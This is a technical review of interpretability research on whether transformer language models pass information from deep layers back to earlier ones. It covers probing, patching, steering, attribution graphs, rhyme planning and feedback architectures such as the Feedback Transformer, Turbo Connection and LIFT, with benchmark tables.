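*SubTokenTest* reports that character information in misspelt words rises in early layers and again in deeper ones. Random letters and symbols also show a second rise, although they have no intended word, so slow processing of the characters themselves could explain all of these cases. The result for misspelt words would also fit the WORK example if the model recognised the intended word between the two rises and used it to clarify the letters.

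Models do much better when they can write letters out as tokens and read them back. One task in *SubTokenTest* is to reconstruct a text from a log of keystrokes. DeepSeek-V3 never succeeded, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, succeeded 94% of the time.

### Stages and effective depth

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* proposes four stages: detokenization, in which the model assembles words; feature engineering, in which it builds up features; prediction ensembling, in which it collects evidence for the next token; and residual sharpening, in which it narrows the choice. An exchange of information between representations of words and letters would most plausibly happen in the first two stages.

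Csordás and colleagues provide some support for this. For each layer of Llama 3.1 70B, they measured whether its output pointed in the same direction as the existing state, which strengthens it, or in the opposite direction, which erases it. After a brief strengthening phase near the start, layers in the first half mostly erased. Around the middle, layers switched abruptly to strengthening. At about the same depth, the logit lens's predictions began to approach the model's final prediction. If the representation of a word corrected that of a letter, some erasure would be necessary, but the measure does not identify what a layer erases.

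Gupta and colleagues describe prediction across layers as "Guess-then-Refine". At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens's top-ranked token was one of the ten most common tokens in more than 75% of cases, while about a third of the model's final predictions were among those ten. By the last layer, about 80% of these early guesses had changed. The tuned lens may account for part of the early skew towards common tokens, because it favours them when it has little information, though Gupta and colleagues ran checks intended to rule this out. The early guess and the final prediction are both candidates for the next token, so replacing one with the other does not require one level of representation to act on another.

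They also found that easy tokens need fewer layers. Words like "the" and punctuation marks became readable in earlier layers than nouns and verbs. When the model completed "The Statue of Liberty is located in", "New" took more layers than "York" or "City". This seems to contradict Csordás and colleagues, who found that harder problems do not use deeper layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same result as Csordás and colleagues, and also reports that models trained to reason at length do not use deeper layers.

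The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Gupta and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which the eventual token ranks highly, while Csordás and colleagues measured how strongly each layer affects later computation. A token can be readable early while the remaining layers continue to adjust its probability. The architecture also does not require fixed depth. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers, although they examined only four problems.

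*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) concludes that most layers make similar small updates and do not assemble an answer step by step. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, warn against treating such similarity as evidence that layers are idle. Their score measures how quickly states become less alike as the distance between layers grows. Because every layer inherits the sum of all the previous ones, even a network of $L$ layers that each added something entirely new would score only

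$$F_L = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

which is always below 2. Fifteen of their 16 measurements fell below this value, mainly because the updates of different layers are correlated. Top-down influence can produce such a correlation. In the three-layer WORK network, layers 2 and 3 both raise K and lower R, so their updates point in similar directions, yet the influence of the word on the letter depends on both.

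### What the order of appearance can show

The order in which properties appear across layers can be evidence against top-down influence. If a model has identified a letter by layer 5, a word it first represents at layer 10 cannot have influenced that identification in the same forward pass. But this assumes that the word was absent from the earlier layers, and a probe's failure to find it there is weak evidence of that.

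There are several possible explanations when the low-level property changes last. BERT processes the whole sentence at once, so "playoffs" and "six hits" are available from the first layer. These words could change Toronto's classification from city to team without any influence from its semantic role, but take a few more layers. The order may also be an artefact of the probes. If two properties develop together but one is harder to read, the probe for that property will detect it later.

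Better probes would not solve this problem. In the three-layer WORK network, K rises from 0.5 to 0.54 in layer 2 and to 0.62 in layer 3 because the word supports it. Suppose another network has no connection from the word to the letters, but the smudge has left a faint trace of K's last stroke. Its layers 2 and 3 use this trace to add the same 0.04 and 0.08 to K and subtract the same amounts from R. For this input, the two networks have identical letter and word values after every layer, so a probe of those values gives identical results. The networks differ only if an experimenter holds the word at 0, in which case K stays at 0.5 in the original network but still rises to 0.62 in the other.

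## What interventions on a model's internal states show

In the three-layer WORK network, holding the word at 0 shows whether the word raises K. Researchers can run a similar test on a real language model by changing an internal state during a forward pass, letting the remaining layers run, and comparing the outcome with an unchanged run. Such experiments have shown that late states could often help earlier layers if they were passed back to them, and that a word the model has yet to write can affect the words before it. They have not yet settled whether recognising a word changes the model's representation of its letters.

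### How the interventions work

Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run of a model with a state from another run. The two prompts usually differ in one respect and lead to different answers. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the second prompt flips one fact. The researchers then restore a single state from the original run and measure how far the answer moves back. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the relevant information is.

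A patch might change the answer merely by disturbing the model. To test this, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) turned the patched state $h$ towards a random direction while keeping its length:

$$\tilde{h} = \lVert h \rVert \left(\alpha\,\hat{h} + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\hat{u}\right)$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the original direction and $\hat{u}$ is a random one at right angles to it. With $\alpha = 1$ the state is unchanged, and with $\alpha = 0$ it is random. The researchers tried this on about 65,000 patches that had led LLaMA 3.1 8B to the right answers to maths problems, and found that success depended on the content of the state.

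Ablation removes the output of a component, such as an attention head. Setting the output to zero is simplest, but it can create a state that never occurs in normal use. Researchers therefore often substitute the component's average output, or its output on a prompt with a different answer, as Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) do in *Same Task, Different Circuits*. As a control, researchers usually remove the same number of randomly chosen components.

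Steering adds a vector to a state. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, use it to change rhymes. To make a model rhyme with "pain" instead of "sick", they average the states at the end of many lines of each kind and add the difference at a single token:

$$h \leftarrow h + 1.5\,\left(\bar{h}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{h}_{\text{sick}}\right)$$

The vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of lines, so the sets should differ only in the property of interest.

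An attribution graph is a diagram of which internal features led to an output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. They

1. trained a substitute for the model's feedforward parts, with 30 million features that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept
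2. ran a prompt through the substitute, keeping the original model's attention weights and adding error terms for whatever the features missed
3. calculated how much each active feature directly contributed to later features and to the output
4. dropped the features with little influence and grouped the rest by meaning
5. suppressed or boosted some of these groups in the original model, to check the graph's predictions.

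The last step is essential because the graph describes the substitute, not Claude. The graph also takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't show why a head attended to one word and not another. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Copying late states into earlier layers

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon as the performer and Yoko Ono as his spouse. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied where this happens in six models. It used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a state into an unrelated prompt and reads the state's content from the text the model generates. When LLaMA 2 7B answered correctly, the intermediate answer (Lennon) first became readable at layer 9 of 32 on average, at the word "Imagine". The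 final answer became readable around layer 16, at the last word of the prompt.

If the second step starts late, the layers that remain may not contain the fact it needs. Biran and colleagues tested this idea with back-patching. They ran a prompt, saved the state at one position after a late layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the saved state at the same position in an earlier layer. They used only questions that a model had got wrong although it could answer both steps separately. These are the shares of failures that back-patching corrected:

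| Model | Patch at the end of the first step ("Imagine") | Patch at the last token ("is") |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

The percentages are high partly because of how Biran and colleagues counted. A failure counts as corrected if any combination of source and target layer gives the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has up to 496 combinations. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of giving the right answer by luck, 39% of failures would count as corrected. Real combinations are not independent, and a meaningless disturbance would seldom produce an answer as specific as "Yoko Ono", but the figures are upper limits on what a good choice of layers could achieve. Biran and colleagues say back-patching is not yet practical because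 nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

In back-patching, the experimenter runs the model twice and copies a state from a late layer in the first run into an early layer in the second. An ordinary forward pass has no such path, although *Back Attention* (2025) builds a similar one into the model. The answers that back-patching corrects are therefore evidence that the model makes some errors because it lacks this path, and they also show that early layers can make some use of a late state. But a state moved from layer 20 to layer 5 passes through layers 6 to 20 again, so the extra computation may help as much as the information. The experiment also doesn't clearly involve different levels of representation, since John Lennon is no more abstract than Yoko Ono.

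Experiments with other kinds of input have had mixed results. Models that accept both pictures and text are better at counting words in a list than objects in an image. Nikankin and colleagues found that the states for an image come to resemble those for the equivalent text only in later layers, too late to have much effect on the words that follow. Back-patching the image states closed an average of a third of the accuracy gap between image and text, across several tasks and three models. *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) found that, in two audio models, inserting states from successful runs into failed ones worked well at the original layer or slightly above it. Inserting them eight layers lower improved accuracy by at most 7 percentage points, so late states are not always in a form that early layers can use.

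The explanation that the first answer comes too late is also disputed. In the data from Biran and colleagues, the intermediate answer appeared later in failures than in successes for four of the six models, but slightly earlier for the other two. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied questions with up to four steps. For four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the last word at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer became readable at the subject (layer 5.6). For two-step questions, they found the expected order. They suggest that shallow layers recall many related facts at once and that later attention selects among them. On this account, back-patching helps because it strengthens the early recall. The failures would then have a different cause, but late states would still be useful in early layers.

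### Sentences that need a second reading

In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first think the man hunted the deer, and have to revise this at "ran". A person can look back, but because of the causal mask, a transformer can represent the correct reading only from "ran" onwards.

Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied such sentences in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*. They divided the models' states into features and looked for the ones that determined how a model continued the sentence. Most of the active features matched one reading, but some matched the other, so the models seemed to give weight to both at once. A model that keeps both readings may not need to rebuild its analysis at "ran", because it can give more weight to the reading that fits. When the models later answered questions about the sentence,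 they did not reuse the features that had determined the continuation. This is evidence against the idea that they repair their first analysis and then consult it.

If a text is given to a model twice, the state at "deer" in the second copy can draw on "ran" in the first, even though "ran" comes after "deer" in the text. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer et al., 2024) found that vectors taken from the second copy represent a text better than vectors from a single copy. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) found that repeating the prompt also made several widely used models more accurate when they answered without written reasoning.

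Repetition gets around the causal mask, giving words access to later context much as BERT's bidirectional attention does, but it does not create a path from deep layers to shallow ones. If the model works out at layer 20 of the first "ran" that the deer did the running, the second "deer" can use this only from layer 21 on. Its first 20 layers have access to the words that followed the first "deer", but not to that interpretation of them.

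### A rhyme chosen before the line is written

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline token, before the second line had begun, although the researchers had expected the model to improvise and look for a rhyme at the end of the line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated the "rabbit" and "habit" features. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", through features that are active before comparisons.

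To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues changed these features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. When they suppressed the features for both words and boosted one for "green", the last word was affected only if they made the change at the newline. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which leads naturally to its new ending.

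"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems investigated. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the substitute model used to analyze it may have lacked the right features.

#### The route through the layers

Maar and colleagues traced such a plan by layer and position in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. One prompt ended its first line with "brick", and the model continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When they steered the state at the newline towards rhymes with "rain", the line ended "enduring sun and rain". The influence took this route:

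| Position | Layers | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The newline after the first line | 27 | The steering vector changes the planned rhyme |
| Words of the second line | 30 and 31 | Two attention heads bring in the rhyme from the end of the first line |
| The same words | 30–39 | The feedforward parts turn it into scores for the next word |

To check the middle step, the researchers removed the steering vector and set only the two heads' outputs to their values under steering. In four couplets, this restored 59–93% of the effect on the choice between the original and steered wording.

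Every step leads to a higher layer or stays within one. A plan at layer 27 of the newline can therefore affect the first 27 layers at later words, such as "enduring", only through the words the model has already written (the token channel). The plan can still guide a whole line without a deep-to-shallow path, through this channel and ordinary attention in the upper layers.

#### How common such plans are

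Models differ in where they store the plan for a rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, patched states from couplets with a different rhyme into models of up to 70 billion parameters. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line worked in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, where patching the newline began to work. At layer 33, patching the newline produced the new rhyme 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect at any layer, although probes could decode the coming rhyme at the newline in all three models. Qwen and Llama evidently had the information at the newline but did not use it, and relied on the rhyme word itself.

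Ma and Rui also identified the heads responsible for the change in Gemma-3-27B. Patching one head at a time had no measurable effect, but patching five together produced the new rhyme 46% of the time. They then isolated the route from the rhyme word through these heads to the newline. They ran the original prompt with only the state at the rhyme word replaced, saved the heads' outputs, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. This produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at the newline.

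It is harder to establish whether a model also chooses the earlier words of the line to suit the rhyme. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model complete the rest. In all 23 models they tested, the new ending matched the missing rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) were more sceptical in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They steered Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme and found that a line written for it made the rhyme no easier to reach than the original line did. Their method misses many rhyme features, which may have weakened the steering. But their test is also stricter than Maar and colleagues' test, because it requires the new line to suit the new rhyme better than the old line does.

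### A planned noun and its article

Hanna and Ameisen found a clearer effect over a shorter distance. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the noun that fits is "accountant". Qwen-3 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always predicted "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually predicted the correct article, and its features for "accountant" were already active at "is".

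When Hanna and Ameisen set the features representing a planned noun that takes "an" to zero, "an" became less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely. Boosting random features did not help. For nouns that take "a", the planned noun made almost no difference, probably because "a" is the default.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature favours "an" directly, which could happen if its vector points partly towards the output for "an". They changed the planning features again while freezing all the other features. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an".

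This is good evidence of functional top-down influence in a broad sense, because a choice about meaning affects a choice that depends on sound, at one position and within one forward pass. But the influence is on what the model is about to write, whereas the WORK example is about what the model has read. Choosing the right article for a planned noun does not require the noun to change the interpretation of any evidence.

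### Removing whole layers

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, tested how much later layers depend on earlier ones, mainly in Qwen3-8B. If $\Delta^m$ is what layer $m$ adds to the stream in a normal run and $\bar{\Delta}^m$ what it adds after an intervention on an earlier layer $s$, they measure the disturbance as

$$D(s, m) = \frac{\lVert \Delta^m - \bar{\Delta}^m \rVert}{\lVert \Delta^m \rVert}$$

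They used four interventions:

- skipping layer $s$ throughout
- skipping it only while the model reads the prompt
- subtracting its contribution from the input of one later layer and recomputing only that layer
- doing the same subtraction only at the tokens the model generates.

In all four, interventions on middle layers tended to cause the largest disturbances. Skipping a layer while the model processed the prompt also affected later text, an effect that must have passed through the stored keys and values.

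In the three-layer WORK network, layer 1 adds 0.2 to the word. If an experimenter subtracts this from the input of layer 2, that layer adds $(0, 0, 0.2)$ instead of $(0.04, -0.04, 0.2)$ to K, R and WORK, a disturbance of about 0.27. The disturbance correctly indicates that layer 2 depends on layer 1. But it would be the same if two other quantities had changed by 0.04, so it does not show that a word influenced letters.

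Zhang and colleagues have separate evidence about levels of representation. They trained probes to recognise patterns such as ABBA in "cat dog dog cat", and tested them on sequences with entirely different words, such as "oil pig pig oil". The probes worked best in the middle layers, where individual tokens were harder to identify. The researchers also ranked attention heads by how strongly each seemed to combine information rather than preserve it. In Gemma3-12B-IT, accuracy fell most when they removed the combining heads first, least when they removed the preserving heads first, and by an amount in between when they removed heads at random.

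These results support the view that the model builds abstract patterns from words and that later layers depend on those patterns. Some of that dependence may well be top-down, because the later layers have to turn an abstract pattern into a particular word. To find out, researchers would have to change the pattern in a middle layer and then track a specific lower-level property.

### What a decisive test needs

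A test of the WORK example in a language model could use a damaged word, such as "wor#" in "She took the train to wor#". The context suggests "work", so the missing letter should be K. The experiment would need four parts.

1. *Define the levels independently.* The experimenters train a letter probe on random strings such as "qzvk", so that it cannot rely on knowledge of words. They find the model's representation of the word "work" from phrases such as "what people do for a living", which contain none of its spelling.
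2. *Change only the higher level.* At the last fragment of "wor#", in a layer where the model has recognised the word, they replace the representation of "work" with that of "word". In the same layer, the letter probe should still give its original reading.
3. *Look for a later change at the lower level, at the same position.* In the layers above, the letter probe's reading should move from K towards D.
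4. *Connect this change to behaviour.* The model should now answer that the missing letter is D. The experimenters then keep the new word in place but hold the letter representation at its original value. If the answer returns to K, it depended on the letter level.

The last part distinguishes the two theories of speech perception, TRACE and Merge. If the model still outputs D while its letter representation encodes K, the word must have influenced the output directly, as in Merge.

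In symbols, let $w^\ell$ be the part of the state at layer $\ell$ that represents the word, $c^m$ the part at layer $m$ that represents the letter, and $w'$ the replacement word. The second and third parts require

$$c^{m}\!\left(w^{\ell} \leftarrow w'\right) - c^{m} \;\begin{cases} = 0 & \text{for } m = \ell \\ \neq 0 & \text{for some } m > \ell \end{cases}$$

Comparing the missing letter with the visible ones would also help. If experimenters replace the language model's representation of "work" with that of "fork", the new word conflicts with the visible W. In the 1981 model, a word has most influence where the evidence for a letter is weak, so the W should mostly remain. A language model that only looks up the spelling of the word it represents would change the W to an F as readily as it fills in the missing letter. Keeping the W would resemble perception, while changing it would be the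 kind of retrieval that language models already perform when they spell out an intact token.

#### What could go wrong

A vector inserted into the residual stream at layer 15 is still part of the sum at layer 20, unless a layer in between cancels it. A letter probe at layer 20 might therefore respond to the inserted vector itself, even if no layer had used it. Freezing the layers in between, as Hanna and Ameisen did with their features, would test for this. If the probe's output still changes when those layers are frozen, the probe is responding to the inserted vector directly.

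Features can also mix levels. Claude's "green" feature is active for the word in many contexts, including misspellings, which suggests that it represents more than one string of letters. Injecting the "rabbit" feature into one poem produced a line that ended in "a timid hare", so that feature apparently carries meaning as well as the word. But other features in the same rhyme graphs promote parts of words, such as the "ab" in "rabbit". An experimenter who transplants a group of features labelled "work" could easily include one for its last letter, so the probe's reading of the letters must stay the same in the layer where the experimenter intervenes. Even this check cannot rule out letter information in a form that the probe can't detect.

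Patched states may be unlike anything the model normally encounters. *Represented but misread* (2026) exchanged states between a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. On one measure, states from the fine-tuned model pushed the base model to −0.48, far past the fine-tuned model's own score of −0.04 and an effect that neither model shows by itself. Strong steering carries a similar risk. To make Claude give synonyms instead of antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had to boost the relevant features to six times their normal activity. Replacing "work" with another word that fits the visible letters, at normal strength, would keep the state closer to natural ones.

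Finally, later layers can repair the damage from an ablation, which makes an influence look weaker than it is. Even in the three-layer WORK network, if an experimenter sets the word to 0 once, after layer 1, K stays at 0.5 in layer 2 but also reactivates the word in that layer, and the word raises K to 0.54 in layer 3. Normally K reaches 0.62, so a single ablation removes only two-thirds of the word's influence. To remove all of it, the experimenter has to hold the word at 0 in every layer. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which self-repair seemed to cancel the effects of single-layer ablations in Llama models, although its own ablations clearly changed the predictions of Gemma-3-12B.

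Self-repair and the limits of probes would make a failure to find any change in the letter hard to interpret. The experimenters could first try the method on a small transformer built to let words correct letters. If the method detected the influence there but not in a trained language model, the negative result would be some evidence that the trained model lacks it.

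## Transformers trained to pass deep states back to early layers

Back-patching corrected errors by copying deep states into the early layers of models that had not been trained to use them. Several research groups have instead built a path from deep layers to early ones into the architecture and trained models with it. In most of their designs, the state of a deep layer at one token goes to early layers at later tokens. Models with this feedback usually do better than ordinary transformers trained on the same amount of text, but the advantage shrinks or disappears when the ordinary transformers get the same amount of training computation.

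### The Feedback Transformer

An attention head in layer 5 of an ordinary transformer reads what layer 4 computed at earlier tokens. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, replaced the separate records for each layer with a single memory per token, which mixes the states of all layers:

$$m_t = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \beta_\ell\, h_t^{\ell}, \qquad \beta = \mathrm{softmax}(w)$$

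The weights $w$, one per layer, are the only new parameters. Every layer at later tokens attends to these memories, so even the first layer can use the deepest state of any earlier token.

The design helped most on tasks in which something changes at every step. In one, the model had to follow a program of 100 simple statements, such as "x = 5" or "if x == 4: y++". With three variables, the Feedback Transformer was right 99.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for an ordinary transformer. Increasing the ordinary model's layers from four to eight raised its accuracy only to 47.4%. According to Fan and colleagues, each update in an ordinary transformer moves the variable's value up one layer, until no layers are left.

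They also varied which layers the memory contains, using a small language model that predicts text letter by letter. A memory made from the top layer alone worked almost as well as one made from all layers, while a memory made from the first layer was no better than ordinary attention. In another version, each layer could read only its own earlier states and those of the layers below it. This version did clearly worse than full feedback, so the advantage came from access to deeper states and not just from recurrence.

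### Why feedback conflicts with parallel training

During training the whole text is already known, so an ordinary transformer runs each layer on all tokens at once. A text of 4,096 tokens passes through a 16-layer model in 16 successive steps. If the top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next token, layer 1 can't process the second token until layer 16 has processed the first. The same text then takes 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 successive steps. The amount of arithmetic hardly changes, but training is slower because graphics processors get their speed from doing many calculations at the same time.

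The Feedback Transformer took 3.5 days to train on a collection of Wikipedia articles, while an ordinary transformer took 1.2 days. Text generation has no such slowdown, because a language model produces tokens one at a time anyway.

Later designs differ mainly in how they handle this conflict. Staircase attention (2022) runs one shared transformer block repeatedly over overlapping groups of tokens, feeding the states from each step back in with new tokens. TransformerFAM (2024) processes text in segments, and each layer attends to its own summary of earlier segments. This is closer to a lateral loop than to top-down feedback because each layer's output returns to the same layer.

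Hao and colleagues introduced continuous chain of thought in 2024 under the name Coconut. It confines feedback to a few steps between a question and its answer, in which the model writes no tokens and instead takes its last hidden state as the next input. A hidden state can carry much more information than a token. Training has to run these steps in sequence, and *Turbo Connection* says it also needs a gradual curriculum built from existing written reasoning. Tirosh and colleagues doubt that such late training is enough for a model to learn to use a new kind of input.

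### Turbo Connection

*Turbo Connection* adds 15 to 45 downward links to an existing language model and then fine-tunes it. A link from layer $s$ to layer $\ell$ changes the state at position $i$ to

$$h_i^{\ell} = \text{(ordinary output of layer } \ell) + \alpha\, D\, h_{i-g}^{s}$$

$D$ is a learned matrix that starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the link. The model processes tokens in groups of $g$, and each token reads from the one $g$ places earlier, so it can still process the tokens within a group in parallel. On sequences of about 155 tokens, groups of 4 required 39 successive passes and made each training step 4.9 times as long as usual. Groups of 16 required 10 passes and made each step 1.4 times as long.

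With groups of 4, these were the accuracies after fine-tuning:

| Model | Parity, without and with links | Arithmetic, without and with links | Word problems, without and with links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 92.9%, 100% | 38.2%, 42.7% | 7.2%, 8.3% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 53.8%, 100% | 36.1%, 45.8% | 15.9%, 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4%, 100% | 48.3%, 51.9% | 23.9%, 24.8% |

In the parity task, the model had to determine whether a string of up to 70 digits contained an odd number of ones. It also had to solve word problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, without writing out any reasoning.

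Qwen's score of 53.8% without feedback, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, probably reflects a failure to learn the task in the available training, not a limit of its architecture. Unlike the $S_5$ task, parity can be solved by a transformer with a fixed number of layers, because counting the ones is enough, and the smaller Llama model reached 92.9% without feedback. Qwen's jump to 100% is therefore weaker evidence that feedback changed the method the model learned than a test on longer strings. After training on strings of at most 10 digits, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with links made no mistakes on strings of up to 30 digits, while the ordinary model did much worse.

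As a control, the researchers fed back only an average of the token embeddings, weighted by the model's probability for each token. With this limited feedback, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 38.0% on arithmetic, no better than without feedback.

### Approximating feedback with repeated passes

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, return the top state of one token to the input of the next. If $e_t$ is the embedding of the new token, the first layer receives

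$$W_H\, h_{t-1}^{L} \odot \sigma(W_G\, e_t)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $\sigma$ maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. The deep state supplies the content, and the token determines how much of each entry gets through.

To keep training parallel, the method approximates this loop:

1. It runs the model on the whole text without feedback.
2. It shifts all the top states one position to the right and combines them with the tokens there.
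3. It runs the model again, at all positions in parallel.
4. It may repeat the second and third steps.

For the words "thanks for all", the first pass gives the correct state at "thanks", since no token comes before it. The second pass uses that state to compute the correct one at "for", and the third does the same for "all". In general, $k$ passes give exact results for the first $k$ tokens and approximations for the rest.

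The approximation can become unstable. Wang and colleagues trained a model with one pass on 75% of the batches and two passes on the rest, and its predictions got worse when they ran more than two passes. When they then used three passes on 3% of the batches, the loss stayed flat for 30 passes.

Because the model can also run without feedback, Wang and colleagues could compare the same weights with the channel on and off. These are the scores of a 1-billion-parameter model after training on 400 billion tokens and instruction tuning:

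| Benchmark | Feedback off | Feedback while writing | Feedback while writing, prompt processed twice | Ordinary model, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary model, 1 trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 67.9 | 71.0 | 71.8 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 46.0 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 46.5 | 47.2 | 47.6 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.5 | 40.6 | 41.7 | 40.3 | 41.9 |

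When the model used feedback only while writing, its one clear gain was on GSM8K. The second pass over the prompt raised all four scores. Training the feedback model took as much computation as training an ordinary one on 512 billion tokens.

Other designs change where the feedback starts and ends. The Latent Recurrent Transformer (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps the state of one deep layer as a memory for the next token. In *T^2MLR*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) send a state from one middle layer to an earlier one, and report that this often works better than a loop through the whole stack.

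*Attention Latent Feedback* lets every attention and feedforward sublayer read the previous token's outputs from the same depth and above. The model learns how much weight to give each depth. It also adds the previous token's top state to the new token's embedding. In a model with 4 billion parameters, of which about 160 million are active for each token, average accuracy on 17 tasks rose from 45.1% to 47.0%. The full-bandwidth design reached 46.3% in the same setting.

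The same paper tested which layer is the best source for feedback to the input. The best was layer 7 in a model with 8 layers and layer 8 in one with 10. In both models, using the last layer instead raised the loss by about 0.004, from around 2. Each result comes from a single run, but the pattern fits the idea that the last layers mostly carry information about the next token, which the model receives as input anyway.

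### LIFT and its teacher

Tirosh and colleagues avoid repeated passes for most of training. Their Latent Information Feedback Transformer, LIFT, feeds back the model's probabilities for the next token instead of a hidden state. If $o_i$ contains the scores for all tokens in the vocabulary at position $i$, the state that goes to the next position is

$$s_{i+1} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{top}_k(o_i)}{\tau}\right)$$

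Here $\mathrm{top}_k$ keeps only the $k$ highest scores. In the language models, $k$ is 1,024 and $\tau$ is 1.5. This value of $\tau$ gives unlikely tokens somewhat more weight. The state therefore keeps alternatives that the token channel discards.

A fusion layer combines the state with the token that actually comes next. It first averages the embeddings of the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities, which the formula writes as $E^{\top} s_i$. Then it adds a correction to the embedding $h_i^0$ of the actual token:

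$$u_i = \big[\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^0)\,;\ \mathrm{Norm}(W_s E^{\top} s_i)\big], \qquad \hat{h}_i^0 = h_i^0 + W_d\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_g u_i) \odot W_u u_i\big)$$

The semicolon joins two vectors end to end, SiLU is an activation function, and the matrices $W$ are learned. The result replaces the ordinary embedding as the input to the first layer.

The states used in training come from a teacher, a separate language model that has already finished its own training. The teacher processes each training text in the ordinary parallel way, and its predictions serve as the states for the new model. Since all of these states exist before the new model starts, it can process every position at once. It learns to predict the next token and also to match the teacher's probabilities:

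$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \Big( -\log p_i(x_{i+1}) + \lambda\, \mathcal{D}_k(o_i^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, o_i) \Big)$$

The second term, with $\lambda = 1.5$, measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is needed because the model must rely on its own predictions after training. For the last 10% of training, the teacher is no longer used, and the model receives states it produced itself in one or two preliminary passes.

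Tirosh and colleagues chose probabilities because a probability means the same thing in any two models with the same vocabulary. Hidden states have no shared format, and another model's hidden states were harder for a new model to predict.

#### Tracking shuffles

The ordinary two-layer model failed the $S_5$ task at 12 shuffles even with forty times the usual training. Tirosh and colleagues trained a two-layer LIFT model token by token, as a true recurrent network, then used it as a teacher for another LIFT model. The second model, trained in parallel on sequences of up to 16 shuffles, solved all of them and was right on 96% of sequences of 32 shuffles and 65% of those with 64.

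LIFT also surpassed a teacher that could not do the task. The teacher, an ordinary transformer, got only 3% of 12-shuffle sequences right. The LIFT model trained from it solved all of them and about half of the 16-shuffle sequences, but failed on longer ones. It probably surpassed its teacher because the teacher tracks the first few shuffles correctly, which is enough for the new model to learn how a single shuffle changes the order.

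#### Language models

Tirosh and colleagues then trained language models of three sizes. The table gives the models' perplexity on held-out web text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

| Model | 135 million parameters | 350 million | 1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIFT | 30.65 | 23.82 | 18.81 |
| LIFT with feedback switched off | 32.44 | 24.96 | 19.62 |
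| Ordinary transformer, same amount of text | 32.43 | 25.15 | 19.79 |
| Ordinary transformer, same computation | 31.04 | 24.32 | 19.17 |
| Ordinary transformer that imitates the teacher | 31.77 | 24.52 | 19.40 |
| The teacher | 29.80 | 23.49 | 18.62 |

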